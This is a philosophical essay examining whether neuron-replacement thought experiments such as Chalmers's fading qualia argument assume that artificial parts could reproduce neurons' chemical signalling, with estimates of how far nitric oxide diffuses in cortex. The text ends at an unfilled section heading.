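# Could artificial parts replace neurons without changing behavior? The possibility assumption in neuron-replacement arguments

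## What does the neuron-replacement argument assume about artificial neurons?

Neuron-replacement arguments are thought experiments in the philosophy of mind in which artificial parts replace a living brain's neurons, the cells that carry its signals, one by one until none remain. Each part does exactly the same job as the neuron it replaces. The arguments are usually meant to show that conscious experience depends on how the parts of a brain affect one another, and that the material of those parts matters only because it makes those effects possible. If that is right, a system of silicon chips with the right internal connections would have experiences too. Mogensen (2025) argues against the best-known version in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* but still considers it perhaps the strongest argument for this conclusion.

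That version comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, but the idea is older. Pylyshyn (1980), in *The 'causal power' of machines*, a reply to Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagined integrated circuit chips replacing brain cells. Cuda (1985), in *Against Neural Chauvinism*, imagined tiny people replacing them in the head of a man named Fred.

### One neuron at a time

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, begins with an ordinary conscious person, himself, watching a basketball game, and imagines replacing one of his neurons with a silicon chip. Neurons exchange electrical and chemical signals with their neighbors, so the chip has tiny transducers, devices that turn one kind of signal into another. These convert incoming electrical signals and ions (electrically charged atoms) into a digital signal. The chip computes on that signal, and effectors convert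 the result into the same electrical and chemical outputs that the neuron would have sent to its neighbors.

Then a neighboring neuron goes. Two chips now sit side by side, and neither has any use for chemicals in its dealings with the other, so Chalmers drops the transducers between them and puts in a standard digital connection. The group of chips grows from there. Inside it the chemistry is gone, and transducers remain only at the edge, where chips meet living cells. In the end every neuron has given way to a chip, and the resulting system, which Chalmers calls Robot, runs the same body through transducers and effectors of its own. (If glia, the non-neuronal cells of the brain, turn out to matter to the processing, Chalmers replaces them as well.)

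The demands on a chip change as more neurons are replaced. The first chip is surrounded by living tissue and must handle every signal in its biological form, while a chip deep inside Robot doesn't have to handle ions at all. Robot might therefore be easier to build than the partly living brains that come before it. The argument can't skip those brains, because it is about what happens to experience in between.

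### Functional organization

Each step of the replacement preserves what Chalmers calls functional organization, the pattern of causal dependence among a system's parts, inputs and outputs. A full specification gives the number of components, the possible states of each component, and the rules for how each component's next state depends on the inputs and the previous states of all the components, and how the outputs depend on the states. It does not specify what the components are made of.

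For example, suppose a simple system has three components, A, B and C, each either on or off. It has a button for input and a lamp for output, and time moves in ticks.

- A is on at the next tick if someone is pressing the button now.
- B is on at the next tick if A is on now.
- C is on at the next tick if A and B are both on now.
- The lamp shines whenever C is on.

If someone presses the button during ticks 1 and 2 and then lets go, this follows:

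| Tick | Button | A | B | C (lamp) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | pressed | off | off | off |
| 2 | pressed | on | off | off |
| 3 | released | on | on | off |
| 4 | released | off | on | on |
| 5 | released | off | off | off |

The same machine can be built from different parts. One version uses three electrical relays, each "on" when its contact is closed. Another uses three water tanks, each "on" when it is full, with valves that clockwork operates once per tick. Both versions follow the same table for the same button presses. They would also agree about presses that nobody ever makes, as they must, because the rules cover what *would* happen as well as what does. Three two-state components have eight joint states, and the button can be pressed or released, so there are sixteen rules of the form "if this, then next that". A brain has far more possible states. In *The Conscious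 Mind* (1996), Chalmers supposes a billion parts with ten states each, which gives a number of joint states written as a 1 followed by a billion zeros. He uses this figure to show that no pail of water or national economy is going to have the organization of a brain by accident.

The relays and the tanks are functional isomorphs, Chalmers's term for systems that share their functional organization at a fine enough grain and are in corresponding states at the time. The grain is how finely one distinguishes parts, states and times. Describing a brain as only two components, the left and right hemispheres, would leave out nearly everything relevant to what its owner will do. Chalmers considers the grain fine enough when it fixes how the system is disposed to behave, and he thinks the level of single neurons probably suffices. He requires corresponding states because a sleeping twin might otherwise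 count as his isomorph while having none of his experiences.

The idea that different materials can have the same organization is old. Block writes in *Troubles with Functionalism* that a wide variety of physical devices can realize any given abstract machine. Philosophers call the corresponding idea about minds multiple realizability, meaning that one kind of mental state can occur in systems with very different physical makeup. Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance is more exact. He holds that, as a matter of natural law, any functional isomorph of a conscious system has the same kind of experience as the original.

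### Four senses of "possible"

The words "as a matter of natural law" specify which sense of "possible" is meant, since something can be possible in one sense and impossible in another.

Conceptual possibility is the broadest sense of possibility. Something is conceptually possible if we can describe it without contradiction. Gold with atomic number 78 is conceptually possible because nobody could rule it out by reasoning alone. But on the view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) traces to Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, having atomic number 79 is part of what it is to be gold, so a metal with atomic number 78 would be a different metal however much it looked like gold. On this view, gold with atomic number 78 is not metaphysically possible, because the world could not have contained it, given the natures of things.

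A particle that travels faster than light, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality*, is metaphysically possible. It is not nomologically possible, which Chalmers also calls naturally or empirically possible, because the actual laws of nature forbid it. A cubic mile of gold, one of Chalmers's examples, is nomologically possible because it breaks no law of nature. It is not technologically possible, because nobody can assemble one now or will be able to in the foreseeable future. A prosthetic arm is possible in all four senses.

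Philosophers dispute some of these distinctions. Some hold that the laws of nature could not have been otherwise, which would make metaphysical and nomological possibility the same, and Chalmers himself equates metaphysical with conceptual possibility. The principle of organizational invariance does not depend on how these disputes are resolved. Chalmers grants that a silicon twin without any experience is conceivable but denies that the laws of our world allow one.

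### The reasoning, and why outward behavior is not enough

His argument for that denial goes like this. Suppose that Robot has no experience at all. The person at the start of the series had plenty, so it must have gone somewhere along the way. It may have gone suddenly, so that the swap of a single neuron put out a whole field of experience. Or it may have faded, and then some intermediate system, whom Chalmers calls Joe, has only dim and muffled experiences while he goes on exclaiming about the bright red and yellow uniforms, quite unable to notice that anything is amiss. Chalmers finds both of these implausible and concludes that Robot has experiences after all. He calls this the fading qualia argument, "qualia" being the philosophers' word for the felt qualities of experience. (A companion argument, in which a switch flips between a neural circuit and its silicon double, aims to show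 that the experiences are also of the same kind. It needs the same sort of parts.)

For this to work, Joe has to match the original person in internal organization as well as behavior. In the button-and-lamp example, a third machine could match the other two only in behavior. It has a single dial with eight positions, one for each possible record of the button over the previous three ticks, and a list of which positions light the lamp. Someone who could observe only the button and the lamp couldn't tell this machine from the relays or the tanks. But nothing in it corresponds to A, B or C, because one part with eight states replaces three parts with two states each. A lookup table for an entire person, listing a muscle movement for every possible history of sensory input, would also preserve the behavior but not the organization.

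The opposite failure is also possible, where the activity is copied but the dependencies behind it are lost. In a simulation described in *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025), five model neurons in an artificial visual system all fired when a green light came on. The researchers recorded each cell's voltage and then forced the same voltages back onto the cells. During this replay all five fired as before, even when the light was red, which would normally have made only one fire. The replay copied the activity perfectly, but changing the light could no longer affect the cells, and changing one cell could no longer affect another.

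If the replacement parts preserved only Joe's outward behavior, it would not be strange for his experience to fade. Experience fades every night as people fall asleep, and Chalmers sees nothing odd in that because the workings of the mind change too. Joe's experience might fade in the same way, along with the inner processes that used to accompany it, while some other mechanism produced his speech. John Searle, in a passage Chalmers quotes, describes such a case, in which a patient partway through the replacement wants to cry out that he is going blind but hears his own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers answers that the system has no room for the patient's new belief. The surviving neurons do exactly what they did before and the chips do exactly what the lost neurons did, so nothing is left over that could amount to horror or amazement. Chalmers can give this answer only because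 the replacement preserves the system's organization and not just the patient's speech and movement.

### "The right input/output function"

Chalmers says it makes no difference whether a chip simulates the processes inside a neuron or uses a lookup table to find the right output for each input. At the level of single neurons, organization consists of how each unit responds to the others, not what happens inside it. A separate table for each neuron would therefore preserve the brain's organization, while one table for the whole brain would not. The scenario depends on whether each chip behaves outwardly like the neuron it replaced.

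Chalmers writes that as long as the chip has "the right input/output function", the swap "will make no difference to the functional organization of the system". Read as a conditional, this is hard to fault. If functional organization is a matter of how neurons respond to one another, and the chip responds as the neuron did, then the organization is the same almost by definition. But the argument also assumes that something other than a neuron could have a neuron's local function, meaning everything the cell does, given what it receives, to its surroundings and to its own later responses. That is a claim about physics and biology, which can't be established by definition.

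Writers on the subject tend to grant that artificial parts could replace neurons without changing behavior. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) openly states the premise that a digital equivalent preserves the behavior of both the single component and the whole system. A footnote adds that technological feasibility is irrelevant in a thought experiment. Mogensen mentions worries about replacing single neurons but sets them aside because he disagrees with Chalmers on a different point.

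The assumption raises several kinds of worry. Some are about chemistry. Neurons signal with molecules as well as electrical pulses, and a chip that releases the right molecules needs a supply of them. Others are about space, speed and energy. Chalmers himself wonders in passing whether a silicon part would have enough space to do its work. Another worry is about whether the brain consists of units that can be removed one at a time. As Mogensen points out, a person could accept that a silicon isomorph of the entire brain is possible and still doubt that anyone could produce it by replacing one neuron at a time.

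Chalmers also asks for "precisely" the same local function, but it is unclear what "precisely" means if a cell's states vary continuously and random fluctuations can make it respond differently to the same input. Neural function may also be noncomputable, meaning that no step-by-step procedure a digital computer could follow would reproduce it. In that case, no digital chip could replace a neuron, however small or fast. How much any of this weakens the argument depends on which of the four kinds of possibility the argument requires.

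## Is it enough that the replacement can be conceived?

Chalmers's conclusion is about the laws of nature, so his argument needs a replacement that those laws permit, not just one that we can conceive of. Here is the argument in steps, with the kind of possibility in parentheses after each.

1. Suppose that the principle of organizational invariance is false. Then the laws of nature permit two functional isomorphs that differ in experience. In the simplest case, one is conscious and the other experiences nothing. (Nomologically possible, by supposition.)
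2. If the laws permit such a pair, they also permit a series of isomorphs leading from one to the other, with only a slight difference at each step. (Nomologically possible. This is the bridge premise.)
3. Somewhere in the series, experience fades without its owner noticing, or it vanishes all at once. (Nomologically possible, if 1 and 2 are true.)
4. The laws permit neither of these. (Nomologically impossible.)
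5. So the supposition was wrong and the principle is true. (As a matter of natural law.)

Speaks (2018), in *Fading qualia and dancing qualia*, gives a shorter version of the argument, in which absent qualia (an isomorph of a conscious person without any experience) are empirically possible only if fading qualia are, and fading qualia are not. Because this version moves directly from Robot to fading qualia, a reader could easily miss the separate assumption that the series of intermediate cases is possible.

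Chalmers defends step 4 with observations about the actual world. He says that in every known fundamental law, one quantity depends continuously on another, so a field of experience that vanished when a single neuron was replaced would require a law unlike any other. He also says that conscious beings whose reasoning is in order can generally tell what they are experiencing. People with blindness denial, who believe they can see when they can't, seem to be an exception. Chalmers replies that their belief-forming mechanisms are impaired, while Joe's work as well as anyone's. These observations are evidence that unnoticed fading doesn't happen under our laws of nature, but they don't show that the idea contradicts itself.

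Some critics accept the imagined replacement and object to what Chalmers says about experience, so their objections could succeed even if the chips were easy to make. Mogensen's reply assumes that consciousness has vague boundaries and that conscious neural activity has a holistic structure. In *Let's Dance!*, van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) criticize the companion argument about the switch. They imagine that Bob sees red with his own visual cortex and blue with its silicon double. Chalmers would say that the color changes before Bob's eyes while Bob notices nothing. They reply that there are two physical systems, and that a difference between their experiences doesn't mean that either one experiences a difference.

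### Robot and the brains in between

Chalmers doesn't have to show that Robot is possible. Anyone who offers a silicon system without experience as a counterexample to invariance already accepts that the laws of nature permit a silicon system organized like a person, and Chalmers grants this for the sake of argument. As Cao (2022) points out in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, invariance means only that systems with the same organization have the same mental state, whether or not different physical systems can have that organization.

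The opponent hasn't granted the series, though. Chalmers writes that, given Robot, "we can construct a series of cases" between it and himself, and then describes the series by saying what we can imagine. But two end points can both be possible when the path between them is not. A country where everyone drives on the left can have the same traffic, mirror-reversed, as one where everyone drives on the right. If drivers switch sides one at a time, there is no working traffic system in between. (Sweden had everyone switch on the same morning in 1967.)

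The bridge premise also has to cover much more than silicon, because invariance is a claim about every isomorph. Chalmers wants to include, for example, a population of people who pass signals to one another as neurons do. To get from a brain to this system, he replaces neurons with tiny people, as Cuda did with Fred, or with normal-sized people outside the head who have radio connections to the body.

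This route has a problem with speed. A person needs about a fifth of a second to respond to a signal, while a neuron can respond within a few thousandths of a second. A population could perhaps run the whole organization of a brain in slow motion, but a brain that was half neurons and half people would not work, because the neurons would run far ahead of the people. Chalmers says we can't simply move a circuit between a system and an isomorph that is much faster or slower, and he proposes using a slowed-down or speeded-up version of the system instead. Here that would require either people who respond in milliseconds or neurons that work properly at a small fraction of their usual speed, and it's not obvious that the laws of nature allow either.

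It helps Chalmers that he needs only one workable series for each pair and may choose which one. He also has some freedom over the size of the steps. His switch argument needs only nine intermediate systems, with 10 percent of the brain replaced, then 20 percent, and so on up to 90. He argues that red and blue are so different that at least one of the ten steps must bring a noticeable change. He might accept steps of 20 or 25 percent, but not of half the brain, because one could then say that the switch creates a new person, who would have no reason to notice anything.

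The fading argument is less suited to large replacement steps. It would be bizarre for all experience to vanish when one neuron is replaced, but much less bizarre when a quarter of the brain is. Replacing large regions avoids the difficulties of replacing single neurons, which makes the bridge premise easier to believe, but it also makes step 4 harder to believe.

### Weaker kinds of possibility

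If Chalmers asked only for a series that we can describe without contradiction, step 4 could mean one of two things, and neither would help his argument.

Chalmers doesn't believe that unnoticed fading is a contradiction. He writes that fading qualia "may be logically possible", and that dancing qualia, the more extreme case, which involves a switch, seem "only just logically possible".

Or step 4 could still be about the laws of nature, but then the steps no longer connect. Perhaps our laws forbid unnoticed fading, while in some describable world with other laws, chips replace a person's neurons and his experience fades without his noticing. Both can be true, so there is no absurdity and no reason to give up the argument's starting supposition. Appealing to metaphysical possibility instead would fail for the same reason if the world could have had different laws.

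Many people find it easy to conceive of a system with our functional organization but no experience. Chalmers replies that this doesn't count against a law connecting organization with experience, just as being able to conceive of a world without relativity doesn't count against Einstein's theory. That seems right to me as a point about natural law, but by the same reasoning, merely being able to conceive of a chip that replaces a neuron doesn't support such a law.

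Even a proof that unnoticed fading is contradictory would not make the principle a logical truth. Chalmers explains that it would show at most that *if* one system with a certain organization has experiences of a certain kind, then every system with that organization has them too. That some such system has experiences is an empirical fact, which we know from our own case. Chalmers calls his position nonreductive functionalism, the view that in our world organization is enough for experience, though experience may not be reducible to organization.

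Some other arguments in the philosophy of mind need only logical possibility. Analytic functionalism is the view that mental words simply mean functional roles, so that "pain" means, roughly, whatever state injury causes and that causes wincing and complaint. On this view, it is a contradiction to say that an isomorph of a person in pain feels nothing. Chalmers thinks that a successful argument for the mere logical possibility of such an isomorph would refute analytic functionalism, whether or not anyone could build the isomorph under our laws of nature. Cao similarly allows in a note that we can perhaps set aside nomological constraints if the question is only how to analyze our mental terms.

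The imagined case must be possible in the sense in which the claim under test rules it out. The philosopher Roy Sorensen's standard format for thought experiments includes a separate line, "content possibility", for the claim that the imagined case is possible. *Feldman on Sorensen's Thought Experiments* reproduces an example about the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. In the example, a man named Smith has a justified belief that is true only by luck. The theory is about what knowledge necessarily is, so it's enough that a belief like Smith's is possible at all. In Chalmers's argument, the bridge premise serves as the content possibility claim, and the claim under test is about natural law.

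The same difference affects arguments for multiple realizability. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability*, philosophers have defended the thesis by appealing both to what is conceivable and to findings in biology, neuroscience and artificial intelligence. The appeal to conceivability makes most sense against the claim that a mental state is *necessarily* identical to a neural state. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* explains, that claim is false if a different realizer is even possible. But this possibility doesn't show whether any material in our world could realize that mental state.

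Cao uses the example of a green brain to show that we can conceive of things that the laws of nature may rule out. A brain's color has nothing to do with how it works, and anyone can picture a green brain that works just like an ordinary one. But Cao thinks it plausible that no collection of materials that together look green could duplicate a brain's exact functional properties. If so, the laws of nature rule out a green functional duplicate, even though no law is specifically about the color of brains.

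### Thought experiments that break the laws of nature

Philosophers have argued about thought experiments that break the laws of nature mostly when discussing personal identity, the question of what makes someone the same person over time. Wilkes (1988), in *Real people*, is the best-known critic of the method. In a review of the book, Häggqvist (1992) says she criticizes the misuse of thought experiments in philosophy generally and philosophy of mind in particular, so it's fair to ask whether neuron replacement meets her standards.

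Muñoz-Corcuera (2017) sets those standards out in *Thought Experiments in Personal Identity*. Wilkes models thought experiments on laboratory experiments. A thought experiment should isolate one variable and keep everything else as it is in our world, and it must not contradict any current scientific theory. A human being who travels at the speed of light may be acceptable in a thought experiment about particle physics, but not in one about what a human being can survive. Biological facts also depend on one another, so removing one means changing many others. Wilkes concludes that a fantastical case is impossible if the rest of the world stays as we know it, and that if the rest of the world changes too, we don't know what we would want to say about anything.

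Neuron replacement does better than many of the cases she attacks, because it changes only the material of the parts and keeps the organization, body and surroundings fixed. But this holds only if a chip can perform a neuron's local function. If ordinary chemistry rules that out, the series of replacements is impossible unless we imagine a different chemistry. That would change what many of Chalmers's opponents think experience depends on, and what we know about when people notice changes in their experience may no longer apply.

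A defender could stipulate that the laws connecting brains with experience stay the same while the chemistry changes. I don't think this works, because those laws may involve chemistry, and the argument is supposed to settle whether they do.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, accepts far-fetched cases much more readily. In one of his own, a machine on Earth records and destroys a traveler's body while another machine builds a replica on Mars. Quine had complained that philosophers who use science fiction expect our words to have more logical force than our past needs have given them. Parfit replies that such stories arouse strong beliefs in most of us, and that these beliefs are about ourselves, not our words.

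Parfit distinguishes "deeply impossible" cases, which violate the laws of nature, from "merely technically impossible" ones. In *A Response* (1987), he says that making an exact copy of someone's brain seems merely technically impossible, unlike floating iron, which is deeply impossible. He thinks even deeply impossible cases can be worth considering, and mentions Einstein, who asked what he would see if he could travel beside a beam of light.

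But Parfit says that whether impossibility matters "depends entirely on our question", and that it sometimes makes a thought experiment irrelevant. If we want to find out what we believe about our own survival, imagining an impossible machine may help. Chalmers, however, wants to know which laws connect organization with experience, and he says that intuition is an unreliable guide to empirical possibility. So on this question Parfit's permissive view and Wilkes's strict one lead to much the same conclusion, that the bridge premise is hard to defend if the replacement series is deeply impossible.

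Einstein's light beam is a poor precedent for ignoring the problem. The older physics allowed an observer to catch up with light. Einstein saw that such an observer should find a light wave standing still, which the equations of electromagnetism didn't allow, and he eventually gave up the assumption that anyone could catch up with light. Chalmers wants to keep the assumption that the replacement series is possible and give up the assumption that Robot lacks experience. But if the laws of nature forbid the series, the absurdity may come from the series, and then it gives us no reason to change our minds about Robot.

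The philosopher Simon Beck would allow far-fetched cases to refute theories but not to support them, so a reductio might seem to qualify. Muñoz-Corcuera objects that a thought experiment has to isolate its variable whether it supports a theory or refutes one, and I think he is right. If the laws of nature forbid a replacement series, what would happen in it can't refute a claim about what those laws permit.

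Muñoz-Corcuera rejects Wilkes's laboratory standard. He thinks of thought experiments as mental models, which are better the more closely they resemble the real world. He borrows an example from Tamar Gendler, in which someone pictures four elephants in a neighbor's living room to work out whether they would fit. This works because we know roughly how big elephants and living rooms are. Picturing a chip in place of a neuron is less informative, because the picture leaves out what the chip would have to contain.

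Chalmers supports the bridge premise with more than our ability to picture the series. He grants that neural replacement might be technologically impossible but sees no reason to think the laws of nature rule it out. He writes that we already have prosthetic arms and legs and that prosthetic eyes are within the foreseeable future, and asks why we couldn't have a prosthetic neuron too. Existing prostheses are some evidence that artificial parts can take over biological functions. But a prosthetic arm can be useful without doing everything the old arm did, and its owner can easily tell the two apart. A prosthetic neuron would have to match the old one's entire local function, including its chemical interactions.

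## Could an artificial neuron take over chemical signaling?

In the simplest model, a neuron adds up its inputs from other neurons and sends a spike (a brief electrical pulse) along its output fiber only if the total passes a threshold. If neurons did nothing else, an artificial neuron would only need to add its inputs and compare the total with the threshold, which electronic circuits do very well.

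Philosophers have long known that neurons do more than this, but they have tended to set the matter aside. Michael Tye saw no reason why silicon chips couldn't duplicate a neuron's input-output function. Block replied that some of the brain's mechanisms may be "difficult or impossible to simulate in real time in a small space", and gave the example of transmitters that seep slowly into the fluid between cells. But he then assumed for the sake of argument that the chips were possible. *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (Godfrey-Smith, 2023) quotes the exchange.

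### What the simple picture leaves out

Neurons usually signal to each other with chemicals. When a spike reaches the end of a neuron's output fiber, the ending releases packets of transmitter, each a few thousand molecules, into the narrow gap of a synapse. The molecules cross the gap and bind to receptors, which are proteins on the receiving cell, and the effect depends on the receptor. Some receptors for the transmitter glutamate let charged atoms into the cell and excite it within a millisecond or so. Others, called NMDA receptors, also let in calcium, which can start lasting changes inside the cell. Some of the transmitter may escape from the gap, and *Diffusion-based neuromodulation can eliminate catastrophic forgetting in simple neural networks* (2017) mentions evidence from the hippocampus, cerebellum and olfactory bulb that this spillover reaches nearby neurons.

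Many receptors work more slowly. They set off chains of reactions inside the cell through second messengers, small molecules that carry the signal inward from the membrane. The effects take hundreds of milliseconds to minutes, and often they change how the cell responds to later signals without making it fire.

Neuromodulators are transmitters that adjust how other signals work, often for many cells at once. Neurons in the brain stem send fibers to the cortex and release dopamine and serotonin there, which can raise the concentration in the fluid around a whole population of cells (*Stochastic Hybrid Systems in Cellular Neuroscience*, 2018). Peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, can act over longer distances. *Navigating Central Oxytocin Transport* (2024) describes how signaling molecules like the peptide oxytocin drift through the fluid in and around the brain, partly along blood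 vessels, and affect mood and arousal. Even in the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, modulators act on every neuron and synapse, according to research that Mandelbaum (2022) cites in *Everything and More*.

Nitric oxide is even more unusual because it is a gas. When calcium enters a neuron through NMDA receptors, it switches on an enzyme that makes nitric oxide from oxygen and the amino acid arginine. The gas passes through cell membranes, so it can reach cells that have no synapse with the sender. Inside the receiving cell, its main receptor is an enzyme that produces a second messenger. Hardingham, Dachtler and Fox report in *The role of nitric oxide in pre-synaptic plasticity and homeostasis* (2013) that this receptor responds within 20 milliseconds, and that its activity halves every 200 milliseconds once the gas is gone. *Investigations into Potential Extrasynaptic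 Communication between the Dopaminergic and Nitrergic Systems* (2012) cites evidence that nitric oxide from one cell can change the firing of neurons that have no synapse with it.

Astrocytes, which are star-shaped glial cells rather than neurons, also send and receive chemical signals. Their fine branches wrap around synapses, and by a common estimate a single astrocyte in a rodent's brain reaches around 100,000 of them. Astrocytes take up transmitter, respond to it with changes in their calcium levels, and release signaling molecules such as glutamate. Cao cites experiments in which astrocytes directly controlled how fruit flies startled and moved toward or away from chemicals.

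Finally, a neuron's signals change the neuron itself. Godfrey-Smith points out that neurons don't respond to the "same" stimulus the same way twice, because their normal operation keeps altering them. Cao counts a cell's changes to its own state as part of its output, since they affect how it will respond later. She allows that plasticity, the capacity for such change, might not matter if we compare two systems over only a few hundred milliseconds. But even then some changes matter, such as adaptation, in which a cell's response to a constant input declines.

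This is a problem for one of Chalmers's suggestions, that a chip could look up the right output for each input. Suppose a neuron has ten inputs, each either on or off. If it has no memory, a lookup table needs 2¹⁰ entries, or 1,024. If its response depends on the inputs at the last ten moments, the table needs 2¹⁰⁰ entries, more than a million trillion trillion. Real neurons have thousands of inputs and much longer memories. A more practical chip would store a description of the cell's present state and update it as signals arrive. This is compatible with Chalmers's definition of functional organization, which includes the states of the components, but the designers would have to know which of the cell's internal states affect its later responses.

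### Cao's case against a non-biological duplicate

In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, Cao uses facts like these to argue that few materials could have the functional organization of a brain. Her argument has roughly four steps.

1. What something has to do limits what it can be made of.
2. What neurons do includes all of these chemical processes as well as spikes, and the same process often has several functions.
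3. Few materials could produce all of these effects together.
4. So a non-biological system with the same functional organization as a brain is unlikely to be possible.

The standard examples of multiple realizability make step 1 easy to overlook because they usually involve things with one simple job, such as a doorstop, which can be almost anything heavy. An eggshell, by contrast, has to hold up under a sitting hen but give way to a hatching chick, let oxygen in, and supply calcium for the chick's bones. A designer could easily find a material that does any one of these things, but finding one that does all of them would be much harder.

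Neuroscience supports Step 2 well. ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel, is also a signal that neurons and astrocytes release. It breaks down into adenosine, which acts on its own receptors. A similar molecule can't simply replace adenosine. Cao notes that guanosine also affects neurons through receptors, but only some of its effects overlap with those of adenosine. Evolution makes it likely that one molecule will have several jobs, as ATP does. The online essay *Is the mind a program?* explains that a new mechanism in the brain co-opts whatever processes are already available rather than arriving as a separate module. *The case against medium independence* (2024) attributes the brain's efficiency to its use of an open-ended range of its material's physical properties.

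Step 3 is more doubtful, because an artificial neuron doesn't have to be made of a single material. It could have silicon for computation, a reservoir for each transmitter and a different sensor for each incoming molecule. It could also release the same molecules as the neuron it replaces. If it releases real ATP, enzymes in the surrounding tissue will break that down into adenosine as usual, and designers don't have to find a substitute that does both jobs. So a molecule's many effects are a problem mainly for a part that uses a different molecule.

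A defender of Cao could reply that this takes us back toward biology, because the best sensor for a transmitter may well be the receptor protein that neurons use. Chirimuuta makes a similar point about brain-like computer hardware in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, arguing that if cognition depends heavily on the properties of living cells, the field will have to merge with synthetic biology to reach its ultimate goal. Chalmers could accept some proteins in his intermediate systems, since he only needs Robot to do without them. But an opponent who thinks that experience depends on those proteins would not expect much fading until they were removed, so the argument would have to be about the steps that remove them.

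Hilary Putnam supposed it "overwhelmingly probable" that creatures with different physical makeup share some psychological properties. Cao concludes that this is much less likely than it seemed. Her doubts are mainly about duplicating everything a brain does in ordinary life. She is agnostic or even optimistic about artificial systems that duplicate a narrow capacity under restricted conditions, because fewer of the brain's properties matter in those cases.

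None of this conflicts with the principle of organizational invariance, but if Cao is right, the principle covers only systems much like ourselves. Mogensen likewise observes that the principle could hold even if only systems with neurons and glia are conscious, and cites Cao in support of that possibility. Cao is still a functionalist about the mind, but she argues against the idea that functionalism lets us ignore what brains are made of.

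### How far does nitric oxide go?

Suppose an artificial neuron replaces a cell that makes nitric oxide in a rat's cortex. In *Nitric Oxide Inactivation Mechanisms in the Brain*, Santos, Lourenço and colleagues (2012) give the numbers needed to estimate how many neighbors the gas could reach. They placed a tiny pipette and a carbon-fiber sensor 200 to 350 micrometers (thousandths of a millimeter) apart in the brains of anesthetized rats. They released a few billionths of a liter of nitric oxide solution from the pipette and fitted a diffusion equation to the sensor's signal. The gas spread with a diffusion coefficient of 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ cm² per second (2,200 square micrometers per second), and half of it was gone after 0.64 seconds.

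Diffusing molecules move randomly, so their typical distance from the source grows with the square root of time. In three dimensions the root-mean-square distance is √(6*Dt*), where *D* is the diffusion coefficient and *t* the time. Over one half-life that gives √(6 × 2,200 × 0.64), or about 92 micrometers. A sphere of that radius has a volume of about 0.00325 cubic millimeters. If we assume 50,000 neurons per cubic millimeter, a round figure for rat cortex, the sphere contains about 160 neurons.

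The answer depends heavily on the half-life, and Santos and colleagues collect estimates of it that differ by more than a hundredfold. The table shows the results for four of these estimates, using the same diffusion coefficient and neuron density.

| Half-life | Where the estimate comes from | Typical distance | Neurons in the sphere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 milliseconds | slices of cerebellum, at low concentrations | 11 micrometers | fewer than 1 |
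| 100 milliseconds | isolated brain and liver cells | 36 micrometers | about 10 |
| 0.64 seconds | living rat cortex | 92 micrometers | about 160 |
| 5 seconds | low end of an older range for biological tissue | 257 micrometers | about 3,600 |

The measurement in living cortex is the most relevant one here, though the gas came from a pipette, not a neuron. Even if the half-life were certain, the table would show only how far the molecules travel, not how far away they have an effect, which depends on how many arrive.

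For a small source that releases *Q* molecules per second without pause, the concentration at distance *r* settles at

*C* = *Q* / (4π*Dr*) × e^(−*r*/λ), with λ = √(*D*/*k*).

Here *k*, the rate at which the gas disappears, is 0.693 divided by the half-life. The figures for living cortex give a λ of about 45 micrometers. Santos and colleagues report that the main receptor is half activated at 10 nanomolar, which is about six molecules per cubic micrometer. To maintain that concentration 50 micrometers away, the source would have to release about 25 million molecules per second. Hardingham and colleagues cite a rate, measured outside the body, of 20 molecules per second for each enzyme molecule. At that rate, the source would need more than a million enzyme molecules. It would need about 8,500 to maintain the same concentration one micrometer away.

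This helps explain why published estimates of the signal's range disagree so much. Hardingham and colleagues describe an estimate for a single synapse in which the concentration starts at only 2.5 nanomolar and falls tenfold within about 0.7 micrometers. *Nitric Oxide Regulates Input Specificity of Long-Term Depression* (2007) presents a computer model of the cerebellum in which gas from one nerve ending stays within 10 or 20 micrometers. But the endings lie about 5 micrometers apart along the same fiber and release gas together, so their contributions add up. *The Unexpected Role of the Endothelial Nitric Oxide Synthase* (2024) cites a signal that spread over about 400 micrometers in the hippocampus after a chemical that activates NMDA receptors stimulated the tissue.

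A more relevant experiment recorded from pairs of neurons in slices of cortex (*Non-associative Potentiation of Perisomatic Inhibition Alters the Temporal Coding*, 2014). When researchers electrically stimulated one neuron, the inhibitory currents it received from other cells grew stronger and stayed that way. These currents also grew, by 70 percent on average, in seven unstimulated neurons within 50 micrometers of a stimulated cell. Five neurons farther away showed no reliable change. The researchers attribute the effect on the neighbors to nitric oxide, a gas released by the stimulated neuron. The samples are small, and the 50 micrometers is the distance between the two recorded cells, so the gas may have traveled a shorter distance if branches of the stimulated neuron passed close to its neighbor. Still, if a chip replaced the stimulated neuron and released no gas, those neighbors would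 presumably no longer change as they did.

So an artificial neuron would need many small sources of nitric oxide, placed where the old cell had them, rather than a single source at its center. Some would be on the receiving side of its synapses, because nitric oxide often carries signals backward, from the receiving cell to the ending that has just released transmitter. Hardingham and colleagues place the enzyme and the receptor within 50 to 150 nanometers of each other across the synapse. The artificial neuron would also have to detect a few molecules of nitric oxide per cubic micrometer among at least 10,000 times as much oxygen, as the natural receptor does, and respond about as quickly. *Concepts of neural nitric oxide-mediated transmission* (Garthwaite, 2008) describes the amplification in the natural receptors as astonishing, so a sensor that missed brief, faint signals would miss some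 that matter.

An artificial neuron would also have to let through and use up nitric oxide from other cells as the original neuron did. The gas passes through a neuron on its way elsewhere, and some of it disappears inside. Santos and colleagues suggest that cell membranes may even help the gas spread. A solid chip might let less gas through, or might use up less of it, and cells on the far side would then receive a different signal. Because these are effects a neuron has on its surroundings, they are part of its local function, even though we wouldn't normally call them outputs.

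### Do transducers solve the problem?

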